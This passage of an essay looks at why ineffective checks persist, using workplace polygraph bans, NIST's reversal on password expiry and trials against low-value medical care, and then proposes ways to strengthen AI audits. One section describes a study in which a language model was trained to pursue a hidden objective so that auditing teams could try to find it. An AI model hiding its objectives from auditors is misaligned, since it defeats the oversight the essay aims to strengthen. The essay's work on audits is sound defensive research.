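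The evidence against polygraph screening was strong. The American Medical Association testified that the polygraph did only somewhat better than chance, and another witness calculated that at least 400,000 honest workers failed the test each year and suffered for it at work. The committee also gave an example of a 95 percent accurate test that would label 47 innocent people guilty in every 1,000 tested. That figure fits a group in which about 50 people are guilty. The test would catch 47 or 48 of them, so about half of those who failed would be innocent.

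Even F. Lee Bailey, a lawyer and prominent supporter of the polygraph, would not defend the typical workplace test, which often took no more than 15 minutes. He said "polygraph test" was a misnomer for it.

But Congress had heard similar evidence for years, and its members had introduced almost 50 bills on the subject since the early 1970s. Twelve states and the District of Columbia barred most private employers from even requesting a test, but employers could get around a ban by testing people in a neighboring state. One applicant for a sales job in Maryland refused a test and was told to expect a post in Virginia, where the test would be compulsory.

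Employers said that the threat of a test deterred theft, but the committee received no evidence that employers in states that banned the tests lost more to dishonest staff than employers elsewhere. This lack of evidence is weaker than a study showing equal losses, but employers had a strong reason to present evidence of higher losses if they had any.

Labor unions, civil liberties groups and many businesses that used polygraphs supported the Senate bill. Associations of bankers, railroads, restaurants and retailers backed it, although they had opposed a stricter House bill. They probably found the Senate version easier to accept because, although it banned screening, it let employers test a worker they reasonably suspected of involvement in a specific loss.

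The House passed its polygraph bill 254 to 158, after rejecting a substitute that would have allowed testing under strict federal guidelines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Worker Polygraph Test Ban*. The Senate voted 69 to 27 in March 1988, and the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* became law that June. Employers who break it face fines of up to $10,000 and lawsuits from workers.

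#### Who was exempt

The Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources argued that the Constitution already gave public employees some protection. Federal agencies may also test many intelligence and defense contractors. The CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), an internal memo, said the final negotiations could address any concerns the agency's exemptions had not already met.

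Security companies may give polygraph tests to applicants for jobs guarding places such as power plants, and drug companies may test applicants who would handle controlled substances. Both are forms of screening, and the Senate committee had found no evidence that polygraph screening is valid. Hinkle (2021), in *The Modern Lie Detector*, points out the paradox that Congress allowed the polygraph where accurate results matter most, and concludes that lawmakers cared mainly about privacy and dignity. Another possibility is that they feared blame if a guard who had not taken the test let in a saboteur.

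The ban removed that fear for everyone else. If an employee steals from a shop, nobody can blame the manager for not running an illegal test. The manager also no longer has to worry that thieves screened out by competitors will apply to the shop.

#### What replaced the tests

After the ban, employers still wanted a quick way to judge honesty, and many switched to written "integrity tests", with questions such as "How often do you tell the truth?" These cost about $8 each, compared with $40 to $50 for a polygraph test, according to Hinkle. Congress had considered covering written tests but left them out. The Senate committee said it had received few complaints about them.

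Employers later adopted software that scores video interviews by analyzing an applicant's voice, word choice and, in some products, facial movements. Hinkle argues that this software is a lie detector under the 1988 Act because it infers character from involuntary signals, but a court might disagree.

HireVue, a leading seller of video interview software, stopped analyzing applicants' faces in January 2021 but continued to analyze their voices. Its chief executive cited "public outcry" and defended the technology by pointing to an audit that had found no bias, though such an audit is not evidence of accuracy.

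Dan Quayle, then a senator, opposed the polygraph bill despite having no faith in the polygraph. One of his objections was that Congress might go on to ban other tests just because they were imperfect. The more serious problem turned out to be that a ban on one device left employers free to buy another without showing that it worked any better.

### A reversal: NIST and forced password changes

Many organizations make staff change their passwords every few months. This is a precaution more than a check, but organizations have kept it for similar reasons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended it in 2004, on the theory that a password becomes more likely to leak as it ages.

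People who have to change a password often just increase a number at the end. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2010 study in which researchers used old passwords to work out the new ones. They succeeded for 41 percent of accounts with unlimited offline guesses, and for 17 percent in an online attack.

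In 2017 NIST reversed its advice, saying that organizations "should not" require regular password changes, only a change after evidence of a breach. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) strengthened "should not" to "shall not". The 2025 revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments, according to NIST.

#### How slowly organizations followed

Apthorpe and colleagues checked the published policies of 135 US and Canadian colleges and universities, with figures updated to May 2025. Eight years after the reversal, 27 percent still required everyone to change passwords regularly, 10 percent required it of some people, and 13 percent recommended it. Prestigious institutions, which can usually afford good security staff, were overrepresented in the sample, so the shares may be higher elsewhere.

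At least one institution introduced regular password changes while acknowledging on its website that they were "no longer considered best-practice". It explained that it had chosen an interval longer than 90 days but shorter than "never".

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security dropped the same advice in 2020. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues surveyed German companies before the change and three times afterward (*Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, 2023). When they asked people to describe their company's password rules in 2019, 39 of 54 (72 percent) mentioned regular changes. A little over three years later, in 2023, 28 of 80 (35 percent) did.

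These figures are probably too low, because some people forgot to mention the rule. When the researchers asked about it directly in 2023, 45 percent said their company still required regular changes. The researchers also recruited participants through the federal office's newsletter, whose readers were more likely than most people to have heard about the new advice.

In 2023, 36 people explained why their company had kept the rule. Seventeen said it improved security. Others no longer believed in the rule but had to satisfy somebody else. Five cited official requirements, four their chief executive or internal policies, and three their customers. One company was trying to drop the rule, but "the auditor still has to be convinced."

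*Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) describes regular password changes as having minimal security benefit and raises the question of whether organizations want "to be seen to be enforcing strong security practices". The German answers suggest that some do, though sincere belief was the more common reason.

A reversal by a standards body weakens both reasons. People who believed in the rule learn that the evidence has changed, and a security manager gets an official document to show a boss or auditor. A manager who drops the rule can no longer be blamed after a breach for ignoring NIST's advice. But the manager is not fully protected while a customer or another regulator still demands the old rule, as some do in finance. Standards bodies could speed up the change if, before publishing a reversal, they contacted the auditors and regulators who rely on their advice.

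### Making removal routine

Most useless procedures are never repealed by Congress or revised by NIST. *Safety Clutter* (2018), by Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues, describes how safety work that doesn't improve safety builds up inside organizations. Two departments may ask for the same form, a rule written for one dangerous site may be applied to every site, or a procedure may be far more detailed than the job needs.

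Rae and colleagues argued that adding a safety activity is much easier than removing one. They suggested asking how much each activity contributes to safety, how confident people are about that, and whether the people involved agree. This is sensible advice for finding activities that contribute little to safety, but it is not evidence that organizations will then remove them.

Medicine has better evidence because researchers have run trials of ways to end "low-value care", meaning tests and treatments unlikely to help the patient. In a 2021 review, Betsy Cliff and colleagues examined efforts to carry out Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list services doctors should avoid. They concluded that publishing the lists alone was unlikely to change much. Programs that combined several methods and targeted clinicians worked best.

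One of the best trials studied the prescribing of antibiotics, which do not help with most coughs and colds. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 primary care practices to different combinations of three methods for 18 months. One method suggested other treatments on the doctor's screen. Another asked doctors to type a reason for the antibiotic into the patient's record. The third emailed doctors a comparison of their prescribing with that of the best performers.

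| Method | Unnecessary antibiotics before | After | Extra reduction compared with no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even without any of the methods, so a hospital that tried one without a control group would have greatly overestimated its effect. The benefits also faded in the year after the trial ended, as the rate rose to about 10 percent among doctors who no longer had to write a reason and to about 6 percent among those who no longer received comparisons.

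An organization could adapt these methods by requiring a named manager to justify a check in writing each year, and by telling managers which similar organizations have dropped it. This might work well when habit or imitation keeps a check in place, as it seems to have done when universities switched off AI detectors. It would do less about fear of blame, because a manager who drops a security check could be held responsible for a terrorist attack, a risk that a doctor doesn't face when withholding an antibiotic for a cold.

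An agency could avoid repeating what happened with the shoe rule by suspending a rule at a few checkpoints and running covert tests there before deciding whether to keep the rule.

### Assigning auditors and giving them access

AI developers are unlikely to abandon audits soon, so most proposals aim to repair them. One proposal is to have a third party assign and pay the auditors, so that a developer could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The best evidence for this change comes from the Gujarat experiment, and the economists who ran it recommend the change for other industries.

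For AI, Burnat and Davidson propose independent audit rights, which would let outsiders test a system without relying on the access its vendor chooses to give. They cite Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), who argued that a rigorous audit needs more than sending a model questions. Auditors may also need access to its internal workings and information about its training.

Random assignment could become a formality if only two or three firms were qualified and all of them hoped for other work from the developers. An official who assigns auditors can also be lobbied. Burnat and Davidson note that auditors can be captured, meaning they come to serve the party they are supposed to check. Independent repeat checks would make capture harder, as they did in Gujarat.

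A levy on developers could cover the assigned auditors' fees, but each new auditor would also need time to learn a complicated system. Wider access also gives more people a chance to leak or steal a model. Letting each auditor serve for several years would save time, but it would give the auditor longer to become friendly with the developer.

### Testing the auditors with planted faults

An auditor can be independent and still be unable to find problems. Researchers at Anthropic, including Samuel Marks and Johannes Treutlein, tested this ability more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which did not, could only query the model and had no access to its internal workings or training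 data.

The experiment shows that planting faults is practical, and it supports Casper's point about access. It is weak evidence about auditors in general, because three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent, and the teams knew they were in an exercise. A covert version would mix faulty models or documents into ordinary audits.

Other professions have published their error rates. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 US fingerprint examiners pairs of prints whose true source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.1 percent of the pairs from different people, and wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of the pairs from the same person. A court can use figures like these to decide how far to trust an examiner. Customers and regulators could use an AI auditor's error rates in the same way.

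Planted faults become a formality if they are too easy to find. A developer might choose faults that its auditor was sure to find, and an auditor that saw the same faults every year would learn to recognize them. A body independent of both should therefore choose new faults each year. It should also include sound models in the test, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect detection rate by condemning every model.

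This would be expensive. Making 20 realistic faults to plant could take skilled researchers a long time, and the auditor would have to examine all of them. Even then, if the auditor found 16, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 56 and 94 percent. Several auditors could share one set of faults to reduce the cost, if they kept it secret.

Even a good score would cover only the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant. Anyone who publishes a detection rate should therefore list those kinds, so that readers don't mistake skill at finding security holes for skill at finding deceptive models.

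### Publication, accreditation and expiry dates

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini recommended in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that the law require companies to disclose the main parts of their audit results so that others can review them. New York City's hiring audits support this recommendation, since researchers found many of the audits' faults by reading the published reports. A right to publish would also prevent developers from vetoing unfavorable reviews.

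Publishing an audit report is a formality if the public version omits the important findings. Publication can also lead companies to commission easier audits, because embarrassing results do more damage when they are public. One compromise is to give a regulator the full report and publish the conclusions, the number and seriousness of the faults, and a reason for each redaction. This protects trade secrets better than full publication, but the public has to trust the regulator.

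Costanza-Chock and colleagues also suggested formally evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them, and the auditing executives Avani Desai and Patrick Sullivan want similar rules. Financial auditing provides some evidence. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the US audit regulator could inspect with those whose governments blocked its inspections. The auditors it could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned more often that a client might fail.

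That finding is better evidence for inspecting auditors' work than for licensing alone. A license can become a formality if it requires only courses and paperwork. Accreditation also raises prices and keeps out small newcomers, who may have better methods. Requiring a minimum score in a blind trial would exclude more bad auditors and fewer unusual ones.

An accredited auditor still needs a good standard to apply. Jin and colleagues, who studied the standard for DNA software, advise its writers to state who must do what and the minimum amount of testing. They also recommend involving people other than the standard's intended users, because those users tend to want flexibility. A more detailed standard may go out of date sooner, which matters for AI.

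An organization could also set a rule to expire on a certain date unless somebody shows by then that the check works. US states have tried something like this since 1976, when Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which closes agencies unless legislators renew them. But Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Renewal can evidently become a formality too, perhaps because the people who benefit from a rule defend it.

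An expiry date would be more useful if the law named the evidence needed for renewal, such as a minimum detection rate in a blind trial. New York City makes a bias audit expire after a year, but an employer can renew it with another audit of the same kind, even if such audits detect little. The main drawback of requiring this evidence by a deadline is that a useful check could lapse because nobody paid for the research in time.

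### Incident reports and liability for harm

Audits would matter less if regulators learned about harm in other ways. Burnat and Davidson recommend incident reporting, as do Costanza-Chock and colleagues. In Burnat and Davidson's model, reports give the regulator evidence that does not depend on how open the vendor makes its system. Matching reports to recent audits would also reveal some faults that auditors missed.

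In the model, a fixed share of incidents gets reported. In practice, a developer that expects a penalty for every report has a reason to define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them. A regulator could punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself and accept reports from users and employees. Someone would then have to sort the serious reports from the trivial ones, and a developer could also comply without being useful by filing many trivial reports.

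Burnat and Davidson also propose making developers liable for harm their systems cause, whether or not an auditor had found a fault. This addresses the demand for useless audits most directly, because an audit that prevents no harm would save a developer no money. It also leaves developers free to choose the methods that work best.

But the argument comes from a theoretical model, and liability has well-known weaknesses. Victims may not be able to prove which system harmed them, and a company can go bankrupt before it pays for a catastrophe. Heavy liability could also keep useful products off the market. If courts accepted a clean audit as a defense, companies would again want the easiest audit a judge would believe, much as employers benefited from weak complaint procedures. A court should ask what the audit could have detected before crediting a developer for it.

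### The case against strict standards

A regulator that accepted only proven audits might have none to accept for years, and could miss problems that an imperfect auditor might have found in that time. Banning unproven methods could also delay finding out whether they work, because researchers need real audits to study.

Suppose 5 of every 100 new models have a serious fault, and an audit catches 30 percent of the faulty ones. The audit reduces the number of faulty models that reach the public from 5 to 3.5, which could be well worth the money. But if developers became careless because they expected a clean report, the benefit could disappear. If the fault rate rose above about 7.1 in 100, more than 5 faulty models would get past the audit, and the public would be worse off than with no audit.

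The password and polygraph cases suggest a way to limit that risk. Germany's federal office told companies to look for signs of compromised accounts instead of forcing regular password changes, but companies that had no way to detect those signs could still consider regular changes. That exception mattered because 25 of the 66 people who answered a question from Gerlitz and colleagues in 2023 said their companies had no technical check for compromised accounts. The 1988 polygraph act let most employers use a test in a specific investigation, but required them to have other evidence before punishing a worker who failed it.

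Regulators could treat unproven AI audits the same way. Developers would have to fix the faults an auditor found, but a clean report should not count as a reason to release a model or relax another safeguard until the auditor has shown that the method would probably have caught a serious fault. Auditors could then start work immediately, and developers who want credit for a clean report would have a reason to pay for the blind trials.

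The arrangement would need a deadline, because "the methods are still maturing" is an excuse that can last indefinitely.
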